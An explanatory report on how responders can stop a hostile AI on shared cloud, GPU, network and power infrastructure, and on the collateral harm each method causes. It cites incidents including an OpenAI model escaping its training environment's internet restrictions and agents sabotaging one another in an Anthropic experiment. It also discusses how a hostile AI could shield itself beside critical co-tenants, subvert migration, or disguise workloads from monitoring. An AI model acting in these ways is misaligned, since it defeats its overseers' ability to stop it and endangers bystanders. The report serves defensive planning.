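# Collateral damage from stopping a hostile AI on shared cloud, network and power infrastructure

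## What it means to stop a hostile AI on shared infrastructure

A hostile AI is one that acts against the people it affects and outside the control of those entitled to stop it, whether through misuse or loss of control. It may run on servers that a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) also rents to banks, hospitals and ordinary businesses. A strike is any act meant to stop the AI, from suspending one account to destroying hardware. Collateral harm is harm that a strike does to people or systems that were not its target.

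In a hypothetical case, a freight company rents three virtual machines and runs an AI agent on them to deal with its suppliers. (Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines an agent as a model joined to a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools.) One night the agent begins breaking into other firms' accounts. The freight company's administrator does not answer the phone, so an engineer at the cloud provider has to decide what to do. She finds that one of the three virtual machines shares a physical server with a regional hospital's booking system. She can stop the virtual machines without affecting the hospital, but she cannot rule out that the agent has broken into the underlying server, where it might keep running. Powering off that server would stop the agent there, but it would also take down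 the booking system, including the hospital's list of patients due in the morning.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of AI agents at work, each agent ran as a long-lived service on its own virtual machine, which is an ordinary set-up. Incident responders already ask what isolating a system would break. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells companies to work out beforehand "what can you isolate without breaking production?" (the live systems customers use) and to estimate the cost of doing nothing. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that operators who can't tell how far an AI incident reaches may suspend whole systems unnecessarily.

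### Some cloud vocabulary

A virtual machine is a computer made of software. One physical server runs several of them, each with its own operating system, and an underlying layer of software keeps them separate. A container is a lighter package that holds a program and the files it needs. Containers on one server share an operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are. A customer's workload is the program or group of programs that customer runs in virtual machines or containers. A co-tenant is another customer whose workload shares the same machine, cluster or service.

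A cluster is a group of servers that software manages as a single pool, so a workload may run on any of them and may later move to another. A cloud region is a geographical area in which a provider runs data centres. Providers usually divide a region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres and built to fail independently of the other zones.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The weights may not be on the machines where the agent seems to be running. The freight company's virtual machines may hold only the harness, which sends every question over the internet to a model in another company's data centre. In that case, the agent could also be stopped by shutting off the model there, far from the hospital, but the engineer at the cloud provider cannot do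 that.

### What counts as stopping

An engineer can stop a hostile AI without erasing it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides the response to a runaway AI into containment and threat neutralisation, and counts an AI as contained once it can no longer operate freely. An agent whose files remain on a disk is contained if it has neither a network connection nor a model to query. Telling the agent to stop is not containment, and does little if its tools still work, as Homeland Security News Wire points out. Containment usually requires a less extensive intervention than eradication, which can reduce collateral harm.

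Completely stopping a hostile AI in one place may not stop it elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for an off switch to work: people must identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. It also distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process that component is part of. If the freight company's agent has already planted copies of itself in a supplier's accounts, then after powering off the shared server, or taking more forceful action against it, the hospital would lose its bookings and those copies would be unaffected.

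### The layers an AI depends on

An AI on shared infrastructure needs a machine, a network, electricity, a building and a control plane, which is the software that starts, stops, places and connects workloads. Responders have at least one way to attack the AI at each of these layers.

| Layer | What the AI gets from it | Strikes available | Who else loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Processors, memory, storage | Stop the virtual machine or container; power off or wipe the server | Other users of that workload; with the server, every co-tenant on it |
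| Control plane | A place to run, and the means to start copies | Suspend the account; revoke its credentials; shut down the control plane | Everyone who relies on the account; with the control plane, every customer who must start or move a workload |
| Network | Contact with its tools, its model and its copies | Block one workload's traffic; disconnect a data centre or a region | From one customer to all who use the connection |
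| Electricity | Power for servers and cooling | Cut the supply to a rack, a hall or a whole data centre | Every customer on that supply, and possibly others on the grid |
| Building | Shelter, cooling and cabling | Close the site; destroy it or its electronics | All of its customers, its staff and perhaps its neighbours |

The harm generally widens towards the bottom of the table because the lower layers do not distinguish between customers. But it also depends on the action taken within a layer. Suspending one account and shutting down the control plane happen at the same layer, yet the first may affect a single firm while the second can leave a region's customers unable to restart anything that breaks.

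If the agent queries a model running elsewhere, whoever runs that model can also refuse its requests. OpenAI has built a switch that does this on its research clusters. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a central service called Control Room gives every research job an identification number, which the software running the model checks each time the job requests output. Once someone ends the job, the software begins refusing its requests at most 35 seconds after the instruction arrives. The rest of the job's program may keep running without a model, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes. This disrupts other users of the infrastructure about as little as any method of stopping an agent can, but it doesn't work on an AI that has its own copy of the weights.

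### Three kinds of collateral harm

The most visible collateral damage is harm to co-tenants. The hospital's booking system is connected to the freight company's agent only by the server they share, so it fails when the provider shuts that server down. The provider can avoid this harm by shutting down something narrower than the server or, if there is time, by moving the booking system elsewhere first.

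Dependants are harmed in a different way, because they rely on the service that the shutdown stops. The more useful the AI was before it turned hostile, the greater this harm. Suppose that the freight company's agent, besides breaking into accounts, also schedules oxygen deliveries to a dozen clinics. Even if the engineer stops only the right three virtual machines and affects no co-tenant, the clinics lose their deliveries. Targeting the shutdown more precisely would not prevent this, so the clinics need a substitute for the lost service. The example is plausible, since *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that AI systems are becoming part of essential infrastructure and services.

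A cascade, in which one failure causes the next, can harm systems that share neither a machine nor a service with the target. If the provider takes a whole availability zone offline, thousands of workloads may try to restart in the neighbouring zone at once and exhaust its capacity. A pharmacy chain that had always run in the neighbouring zone may then be unable to start a replacement server. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warn of cascading failures with AI agents, though the warning is not based on a measurement. The agencies say the constant flow of information between AI and other systems raises the risk of such failures and makes AI-specific threats hard to isolate.

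One strike can cause all of these harms. The hospital loses its booking system because it is a co-tenant of the agent, and its patients lose their appointments because they depend on the hospital. The harm then cascades to the hospital across town, whose telephone lines jam with the patients' calls.

### Who is able to stop it

In the case above, the AI runs on rented cloud capacity. It might instead run on its developer's own cluster or on machines it has hijacked, and different people can stop it in each situation.

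In its own cluster, the developer controls the machines, the control plane and the weights, and needs nobody's permission to stop a model. The other jobs there are mostly colleagues' research, which makes a severe rule tolerable. According to Raj, Control Room fails closed, so every research job loses access to its model if the service breaks down. On a public cloud, the same rule would mean that a fault in the safety system caused an outage for any hospital whose software needed a model that night. Owning everything doesn't guarantee a quick stop, either. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions on its training environment in September 2026. Monitoring software caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and someone had to shut it down by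 hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room came after this incident. OpenAI has published neither independent tests of it nor a count of false alarms, according to CIOL, so the 35-second figure rests on the company's word.

(A developer's cluster is not always a private affair. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. They also serve the public, and taking one of them down harms every customer who has built something on it.)

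When computing capacity is rented, several companies share control over what runs on it. The freight company has the passwords, the cloud provider controls the machines and the control plane, and a third company may control the model. Each can stop part of the agent's activity, but none can see all of it. The provider can act without the customer, which matters if the agent has changed the passwords. However, it has to act on infrastructure that other customers are also using, and it knows less than the customer about the agent's purpose.

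Hijacked machines are the worst case because nobody is in charge of them all. Each belongs to an owner who may not know the AI is there and who is using the machine for something else, so the AI runs on the same systems that a careful strike would spare. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI confined to data centres is technically fairly simple, but it is unclear whether shutting down one that has spread to personal computers and similar devices is feasible. The paper's ideas for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid.

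An AI can also fit more than one of these situations. During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, agents from an OpenAI evaluation were active inside Hugging Face's clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* compares Hugging Face's July 16 account with OpenAI's July 21 account. Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild machines, but it could not switch off the model and, when it gave its account, did not know which model it was.

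American guidance is best suited to incidents on the developer's own cluster. Three federal agencies published practices for AI incidents in October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Their definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed, so it excludes an agent that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions. The hospital loses its server either way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance does not address outside parties, although about half of the roughly 30 cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026 reached one. He has an interest in saying so, but the gap is real, and the outside party is often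 the one who can most readily shut the agent down.

### Direct evidence and analogy

The direct evidence comes from the few cases where people had to stop an AI agent that was out of bounds, mainly the two from 2026 just described. These cases provide evidence about how long a stop takes and who has to act, but almost none about collateral harm. Hugging Face apologised for any disruption its response had caused but did not quantify it. There seems to be no public measurement of how stopping a hostile AI affected its co-tenants or systems further away.

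Most of what we know about the collateral damage comes by analogy from cloud outages, grid disturbances, wartime strikes, and takedowns of botnets (networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely). The analogy is good for mechanisms. When a server loses power, every customer sharing it loses service, whether a storm or an engineer cut the supply. The analogy is weaker where the target reacts. A hostile AI could copy itself to another region at the first sign of disruption, and defenders who have to strike repeatedly will do more damage than a single outage would suggest. However, a deliberate shutdown can also do less harm than an accidental outage, because engineers can warn hospitals and other critical users first.

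Studies of hostile AI do not fill the gap. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise provides evidence about how people might deliberate, but not about how servers fail. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that would hunt the rogue system. By design, it excludes the local measures the engineer would have to choose from, such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to data centres.

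Vermeer calls the hunting tools speculative, and there appears to be no publicly known case of a defensive AI destroying a hostile one on shared infrastructure, though companies do not disclose everything. The closest case is the Hugging Face intrusion, in which language models flagged the hostile agent and reconstructed what it had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not say that an AI removed the agent. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence so far that any agent in the attacking swarm tried to stop or report the others. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a research defence that plants false leads to make an attacking agent waste its budget, but does not shut the agent down.

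Most commercial kill switches need a person to trigger them. An authorised administrator triggers the one that the security company CrowdStrike launched in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. A rival product can activate automatically when an agent's security score drops below a set threshold. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals in which 11% said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its job, and 38% said they wait for someone to approve the action.

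AI agents have forced one another off a shared machine in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model were asked to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without being told about the others. Every model tested soon took its rivals for saboteurs. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in a lockout or never settled, whereas 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The experiment is only an analogy for defensive AI, since none of the agents had orders to defend anything. None started out hostile either, and the processes they killed belonged to agents doing legitimate work.

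## Who else is hit when a shared server is shut down

If the engineer in the freight company's case powers off the physical server, she may stop many other workloads besides the hospital's booking system. How many she stops, and whether she could have stopped fewer, depends on how the provider divides up the server.

Providers fill their servers because idle hardware earns nothing. Google uses software called Borg to assign work to its machines. Google's paper *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that half of those machines ran nine or more tasks, each a running copy of a program, and that the busiest tenth ran about 25 or more. Most of the work was Google's own, but Borg also ran outside customers' virtual machines.

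### What an engineer can stop on an ordinary server

The hypervisor, the software layer beneath a server's virtual machines, can halt one of them and leave the rest running, so the smallest thing the engineer can stop is a single virtual machine. *Nanvix* (2026), which deals with packing many small programs onto a server, explains that a hypervisor can't run different customers on sibling processor cores or merge their identical memory, because one customer could then infer another's data. These restrictions protect customers' data, but cutting the server's power still interrupts service for all of them.

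On a server that runs containers, the smallest target is one container, which an engineer stops by ending its processes. But if a hostile program has escaped into the shared operating system, she has to shut down that system and every container running on it. Verma and colleagues describe how Google ran its own tasks in containers but put outside software in virtual machines or other protective enclosures. An escape from one of those containers would therefore mostly have put Google's own work at risk.

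Powering off the server may not affect the hostile AI's files. In a large cloud, they are often stored on other machines, in a virtual disk that the AI reaches over the network, and the physical disks hold many customers' data. The narrowest way to cut off the files is to disable that virtual disk or revoke one account's permission to use it. Shutting down a host can also remove storage that someone else is using. In Google's clusters, even machines with no user's job on them ran storage servers, so a machine that looks empty isn't necessarily safe to switch off. Storage systems normally keep several copies, so losing one machine rarely destroys data.

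### Graphics processors

AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which customers can share in several ways. One is time-sharing, in which programs take turns. Each program keeps its own context, the record of its memory and pending work, so an error in one does not spread to the others, according to *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025). An engineer can therefore stop one program without stopping the others.

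She can also do so if the provider has divided the chip with Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG. MIG splits one GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own processors and its own path to memory. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, says that one customer's instance cannot affect another's work. The smallest unit she can stop is one instance. This separation wastes capacity because the instances come in a few fixed sizes and an operator has to remove running workloads before changing those sizes.

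Multi-Process Service (MPS) wastes less but is riskier for neighbouring programs. It merges several programs into one shared context so that they can run at the same time. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that killing a program in the ordinary way while it has unfinished work on the GPU can corrupt or hang the others, and the operator then has to restart them all. An engineer can kill the program safely if she first uses a separate command to end its GPU work. If she skips that command in a hurry, she could take down every program on the chip even though she targeted the correct one.

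Errors can also spread beyond the GPU where they began. In NVIDIA's example, program A runs on one GPU, C runs on a second, and B uses both. If A causes a fatal fault, B and C fail as well, even though A and C never shared a GPU.

Engineers are reducing this risk. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, modified NVIDIA's driver so that memory faults stop only the program that caused them. They cite a study of more than 2.1 million GPU-hours in which memory faults made up 94% of all faults. In their test, a standby restored the lost work to full speed in 355 milliseconds when they could not confine a fault. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* describes a newer driver that offers partial isolation when each program has a fixed share of the processors.

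It is unclear how often unrelated customers are exposed to one another in this way. *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) describes MPS as the preferred way to share GPUs for serving language models. But by default MPS only accepts programs that run under the same user account, so the programs on one chip may often belong to a single company.

### When many customers share one model

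A provider that sells access to a language model serves many customers at once from one copy of the weights, because a single request leaves the hardware nearly idle. *LLMVisor* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which a small model handling one request at a time used 0.4% of a GPU's processing units.

Requests from different users wait in a queue until the serving software groups them into a batch. The model processes all the prompts in the batch and produces the first token (a word or part of one) of each answer. It then adds one token to every answer at each step, so the same calculation may produce part of a hostile agent's next instruction and part of a clinic's discharge letter.

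The smallest unit that can be stopped here is a single request, which the serving software can drop while it finishes the others. The provider can also revoke one customer's access key. OpenAI's Control Room works at about this level, which is enough when the danger comes from what one agent is doing with the model.

Cutting off one customer is not enough when the model itself is hostile. If a model plants hidden weaknesses in the code it writes for anyone who asks, the other customers are still exposed. So the provider has to delete that copy of the model, which cuts off everyone whose requests it was answering. The provider also has to delete every other copy it runs, or the waiting requests will go to one of those.

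Switching off one GPU can also disrupt several models or several other GPUs. Alibaba Cloud says its Aegaeon system can serve up to seven models from one GPU, so switching off that GPU could interrupt the users of all seven. A large model may instead run across several GPUs, and Liu and colleagues note that a failure on one of them can halt the whole group.

Leaving a hostile workload running may also harm other customers on the same server. In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) put a steady customer and a very demanding one on the same serving software. The steady customer waited 66 times as long for a first token as it did under their own scheduler, which held the wait to 3.2 seconds. Under two existing schedulers designed for fairness, it still waited 28 and 32 times as long. If the demanding customer is a hostile AI, refusing its requests improves service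 for everyone else.

### How many neighbours a shutdown costs

Now suppose that the engineer can't stop anything smaller than a host, perhaps because she thinks the AI has broken into the hypervisors. A provider has 1,000 hosts with 20 workloads on each, and 1% of the 20,000 workloads are hostile. It shuts down every host that holds at least one. (This assumes that it has identified every workload correctly; detection errors would add to the damage.)

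The loss depends on where the 200 hostile workloads are. If they are packed together, they fill ten hosts and no benign workload is lost. (If the numbers did not divide evenly, one mixed host would hold at most 19 benign workloads.) If they are scattered at random, a benign workload keeps running only if the other 19 workloads on its host are also benign. The chance of that is 0.99 to the power 19, or about 83%, so about 17% of the benign workloads are lost. If each hostile workload is on a different host, the provider shuts down 200 hosts with 19 benign workloads on each, which is 3,800 out of 19,800, or about 19%.

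| Placement of hostile workloads | Hosts shut at 1% hostile | Benign workloads lost at 1% | Hosts shut at 5% hostile | Benign workloads lost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed together | 10 | None | 50 | None |
| Scattered at random | About 182 | About 17% | About 642 | About 62% |
| One to a host | 200 | About 19% | 1,000 | All |

If 5% of workloads are hostile, there are 1,000 of them, enough for the AI to put one on every host and force the provider to shut down everything it runs. The threshold is 5% because each host runs 20 workloads.

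The loss grows with the number of workloads on each host. If 1% of workloads are hostile and placement is random, about 8% of innocent workloads are lost with nine workloads to a host, and about 21% with 25. The same arithmetic applies in providers' ordinary operations. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) considers a program that predicts how long virtual machines will run and mistakes a long-lived one for a short-lived one 1% of the time. Once a host has received 70 machines predicted to be short-lived, it is more likely than not that at least one will occupy it for months.

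One hostile workload in a hundred is probably far too high a rate for a real cloud. At lower rates, two hostile workloads seldom land on the same host, so stopping each one also shuts down nearly 19 benign neighbours, however it was placed. Even at 1%, random placement means that about 17 benign workloads are shut down for each hostile one, against 19 in the worst case. An AI would therefore gain little by deliberately spreading its workloads across hosts instead of leaving their placement to chance.

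The provider's own software may spread a hostile job across many machines. Borg places the tasks of one job on different machines and power supplies so that a single failure won't stop the whole job. This is sensible protection against accidents, but it also makes a hostile job harder to remove. Google limits the spread by keeping separate pools of hosts for different types of virtual machine, and a provider can limit it further with cells or shuffle sharding, which confine each customer to a small part of the fleet.

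### An AI that picks its neighbours

Even if an AI can't do much about how many other programs share its server, it might still care which ones do. An engineer will hesitate longer to shut down a server that also runs a hospital's booking system than one full of test programs, so choosing to run beside critical services would help protect the AI from being shut down.

Officially, a tenant has little say in who shares its server. Under Borg, a user may ask for machines with a certain processor or other attribute. The scheduler then finds the machines that fit, scores them by its own criteria and picks one. A cloud customer typically chooses a region, an availability zone and a type of virtual machine, but can't ask to share a server with a named company.

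Determined tenants have nevertheless managed to share a server with a chosen target. In *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (2015), Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues tested three large clouds and did so ten times as often as a secure placement policy would have allowed. They also found that private networks inside the cloud had defeated many earlier methods of locating a target. The study is more than a decade old, so it is evidence that placement has been open to manipulation, but it doesn't measure how easy that is today.

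An AI may not need to aim. If one host in a hundred runs something critical, an AI that rents 100 virtual machines at random has about a 63% chance of landing beside at least one such service. Ordinary scheduling can help it along. Borg deliberately mixes important and unimportant tasks on one machine, so that the important ones can take over more of it when they are busy, which means that a cheap job may well run next to a vital one. The AI does not even have to know about its neighbour, because it is the engineer who must do the hesitating. (She may not know either. To a provider, a hospital's virtual machine can look much like a florist's, in which case the shield deters nobody and the hospital goes down anyway.)

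Other customers on a server shield a hostile AI only if the engineer has to shut down the whole host. While she trusts the hypervisor, she can stop the AI's virtual machine and leave the others running. The AI therefore has to break into the hypervisor or at least make her suspect that it has, which is presumably much easier. Critical services can protect themselves by renting a whole server. This is already a common choice for running AI models, as Jin and colleagues note, though it wastes much of the hardware. An AI on such a server also has no other customers to shield it.

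### Moving the neighbours out first

When other customers' virtual machines share a server with a hostile AI, the provider's best way to protect them is live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another host with almost no interruption. The hypervisor copies the machine's memory to the new host while the machine keeps running, copies again whatever has changed, then pauses the machine briefly and resumes it on the new host. The programs inside don't need to be notified of the move. The older method of stopping the machine, copying it and restarting it takes it out of service for the whole transfer. *Cost of Virtual Machine Live Migration in Clouds* (2011) lists emptying a server before maintenance as one of the main uses of live migration.

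An engineer could therefore freeze the hostile virtual machine, migrate its 19 neighbours and power off the host. Ling and colleagues report that migrations at Google disrupt a virtual machine for only seconds, but their simulations assume each migration occupies the source and destination hosts for 20 minutes. At that rate, moving 19 neighbours one after another would take more than six hours, which is tolerable only if the hostile machine stays frozen.

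Shutting down many hosts at once also leaves too little room to move the benign workloads elsewhere. In the example with one hostile workload on each of 200 hosts, the 3,800 benign neighbours need as much space as 190 empty hosts, nearly a fifth of the fleet. By comparison, Ling and colleagues report as a success a scheduling improvement that raised the share of empty hosts by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points. If 5% of workloads were hostile, there would be no clean host to move the benign ones to.

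Migration also relies on the hypervisor to do the copying. If the AI controls the hypervisor, it may be able to block the migration or tamper with the hospital's virtual machine before it leaves, and so carry itself to a new host. Migration is therefore most reliable when the hypervisor is sound, but in that case the engineer could stop the AI's virtual machine and leave the others where they are. Migration still helps when she thinks a breach is unlikely but wants to power off the host to be sure. If a breach is likely, restarting the neighbours elsewhere from clean copies is safer, though they lose any data held only in memory.

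Even in normal operation, containers are usually killed and restarted rather than migrated. Borg, for example, kills lower-priority tasks and puts them back in the queue when a more important task needs the machine's space. A task typically took about 25 seconds to start, according to Verma and colleagues. A website with several copies would hardly be affected, but a long calculation might have to begin again.

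### When police have taken shared servers

Police seizures show what happens when outsiders remove hardware to reach one tenant. They are an analogy, since the police were collecting evidence of crimes, not trying to stop an AI.

In spring 2009, the FBI raided at least two data centres in Dallas over claims that some of their customers had defrauded telephone companies. Forensic Focus' *When the FBI Raids a Data Center* reports that the warrant for one raid targeted a single cabinet, which also held the systems of dozens of other businesses. Agents appear to have taken every server in that facility, which Core IP Networks ran for about 50 businesses (Miller, 2009, *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center*). The owner of the other business, Crydon, said his site had housed equipment for more than 300 customers. Both owners had an interest in stressing the harm, and an affidavit in the case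 named Core IP's owner, according to Data Center Knowledge, which also found no clear reason for taking every server.

One bystander, Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers, asked a judge to make the FBI return its servers, but the judge refused, according to Zetter (2009), in *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI*.

In June 2011, the FBI raided DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company with servers in Virginia. Its chief executive said the agents wanted one client's servers but took tens of unrelated ones. By his account, at least 120 companies lost their websites and were still offline 35 hours later (Los Angeles Times, *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*, 2011). Many of DigitalOne's customers hosted hundreds or thousands of smaller customers, so the full number was probably much higher. Payment providers were also hit, according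 to International Business Times' *Web hosting firm says FBI took servers in raid*.

Part of the explanation may be physical. According to a correction in Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011), the chief executive later told the founder of Instapaper, a service for saving articles, that the agents had taken one enclosure of 16 blade servers. Blade servers are thin computers that slot into a common frame and share its power supply, so removing the frame removes them all. DigitalOne also had no employees at the site to point out the right machine, according to The Daily Beast's *FBI Seizes Web Servers* (2011). More precise seizures are possible. Six months earlier, the FBI had taken a single server from a Dallas hosting company while investigating attacks on PayPal, as Raw Story (2010) reported.

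The harm lasted much longer when the US government shut down Megaupload, a file-storage site, in January 2012, even though prosecutors said they never removed its physical servers. They copied part of the data and left 1,103 machines with Carpathia, the company that leased them to Megaupload, according to Slashdot's *US Gov't Wants Megaupload Users To Pay For Their Data*. The government then told Carpathia it was free to delete the contents, says EFF, a digital-rights group that represented one of the site's users.

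That user was Kyle Goodwin, who filmed sports in Ohio and had stored months of professional work on the site. In its *Response of the United States to Non-Party Kyle Goodwin's Motion* (2012), the government opposed making anyone else pay to return his files. More than half a dozen requests to the court had failed to recover them by October 2016, according to TorrentFreak (2016). The files may have remained intact on a disk, but the company that could have given him access to them was gone. A provider that suspends a hostile AI's account could likewise cut other people off from their files, unless it preserves the storage and gives the owners another way to access them.

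## What a cloud provider can see of a workload

An engineer can stop a hostile AI without disrupting other workloads only if she knows which workload is the AI. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, published in March 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes this a condition of any narrow response, such as closing one account or cluster.

Cloud providers don't normally read their customers' programs or data, so the engineer in the freight company's case has to judge the workload by who pays for it, how much hardware it uses, how busy the chips are and which network addresses it contacts. Providers record most of this information for billing and maintenance.

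There is direct evidence of how well such signals separate AI work from other computing. The evidence for identifying hostile AI work is mostly an analogy with cryptocurrency mining on hijacked computers, plus a few cases in which a model's developer could read the attackers' requests.

### Accounts and purchases

Account records hold names, card or bank details and the internet addresses from which a customer logs in. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what cloud providers collect, partly by interviewing six of them, and concluded that customers could falsify much of this information. A hostile AI may not have to falsify anything if it takes over an existing account, because every detail on file is already genuine, just as the freight company's records are genuine because a real company opened the account.

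Purchases are harder to fake because the provider itself records which machines a customer rents and for how long. These records make the largest training runs easy to notice. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations, a reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would use about 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 days.

A hostile agent may need very little computing by comparison. The freight company's agent runs on three virtual machines. Even if an AI used a great deal of computing to search software for weaknesses, it is uncertain whether a cloud provider would find the amount exceptional, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). A sudden jump in spending may suggest a hostile AI, but a shop preparing for its Christmas sale can also cause one, and an AI can avoid it by keeping to the account's usual spending.

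Each provider also sees only its own sales, so a job split between three clouds appears as three smaller jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that billing data neither covers machines that customers own nor shows the total that one customer rents from several companies.

### What customer identification adds

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and several proposals would extend this duty to companies that rent out computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version in which the provider would verify who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the machines for. The provider would then have someone to hold responsible and a stated purpose to compare with what the workload does. For example, if a freight company's machines contacted thousands of strangers' login pages, that activity wouldn't fit the company's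 stated purpose.

Current checks are much more limited. According to IAPS, even major cloud providers mainly verify that the customer can pay, and ask business customers for company registration details. Heim and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers in early 2024. In January 2025, the government rescinded the 2023 executive order that had called for such checks, according to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

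Heim and colleagues would focus the checks on the few customers who rent enough hardware to train the most advanced models, which keeps the burden small but leaves out the freight company. Extending the checks to everyone who rents three virtual machines would catch more cases but intrude much more on privacy, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites an objection that such schemes already conflict with privacy rules. A customer whom one provider refuses can also go to another. Identification does little about a properly verified customer whose own agent turns hostile, beyond telling the engineer whom to call, and that person may not answer.

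### Readings from the chips and the power cable

Processors and GPUs have counters that track how busy they are, how much memory and power they use, and how hot they get. A provider can read these counters without seeing the customer's data. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of them once a second from NVIDIA GPUs and built a classifier to distinguish GPUs that were training a model from those running inference (using a finished model to answer requests) or doing non-AI work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulation.

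Training stands out because it requires calculating how each weight should change after the model processes a piece of text. This calculation takes about twice as much computation as the processing, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a GPU's current with a probe clamped around its power cable. They found that the step that updates a model's weights leaves a particularly recognisable pattern.

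| Work | Signal | Data | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers that Heim and colleagues cite | Technical data from each machine | More than 3,000 GPU workloads | 95% accuracy on AI workloads of ten designs | Mostly standardised workloads that researchers ran themselves |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU counters, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, 36 of them mining | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of non-training samples marked as training | 62% of the runs were training |
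| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable, 10 million readings a second | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | One GPU |

These results are good, but they depend on training the classifier on similar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on a single consumer graphics card, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%. Training it on a mixture of GPUs solved the problem. They also tried to disguise training runs as other work. A classifier trained on some of these disguises detected most of the unfamiliar ones, but it missed the hardest more than half the time.

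Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Shutting down a hospital's server at that error rate would be even harder to justify. The number of innocent workloads shut down would also depend on how rare hostile ones are.

Software on the machine reads the counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls that software can invent readings or replay old ones. On an ordinary cloud server the provider controls it, so a customer can't easily tamper with the readings. But an AI that has broken into the hypervisor might be able to, and that is when the engineer most needs to know what is running.

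The probe avoids this weakness because the AI would have to change what the chip actually does to change the current. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training in this way slowed it by 28% to 69%. But somebody has to install and guard the instruments, and putting one on each GPU in a large data centre would be a big undertaking. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a method that needs no trusted counters, in which a verifier gives the GPU puzzles to solve and infers from the delay whether it is busy with something else. The delay shows that the GPU is working hard, but not what it is working on. Doing more of this without disturbing legitimate work remains an open problem.

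### Recognising AI work and recognising hostile AI work

All of this answers a question the engineer isn't asking. A model that drafts discharge letters and a model that picks the next password to try are both doing inference. Their chips perform the same kinds of calculation, and what makes one of them hostile is the meaning of the text. Even a perfect training detector would flag every honest laboratory that trains a model and miss the freight company's agent, which trains nothing and may not use a GPU on its own machines at all. (The 3.06% in the table is likewise a rate of mistaking other work for training. Nobody can read off from it how often a detector of hostile AI would accuse a benign workload.)

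Workloads are even harder to tell apart when they share a chip. If the chip processes the agent's request and a clinic's in the same batch, its power and temperature readings can't show which part of the work was the agent's.

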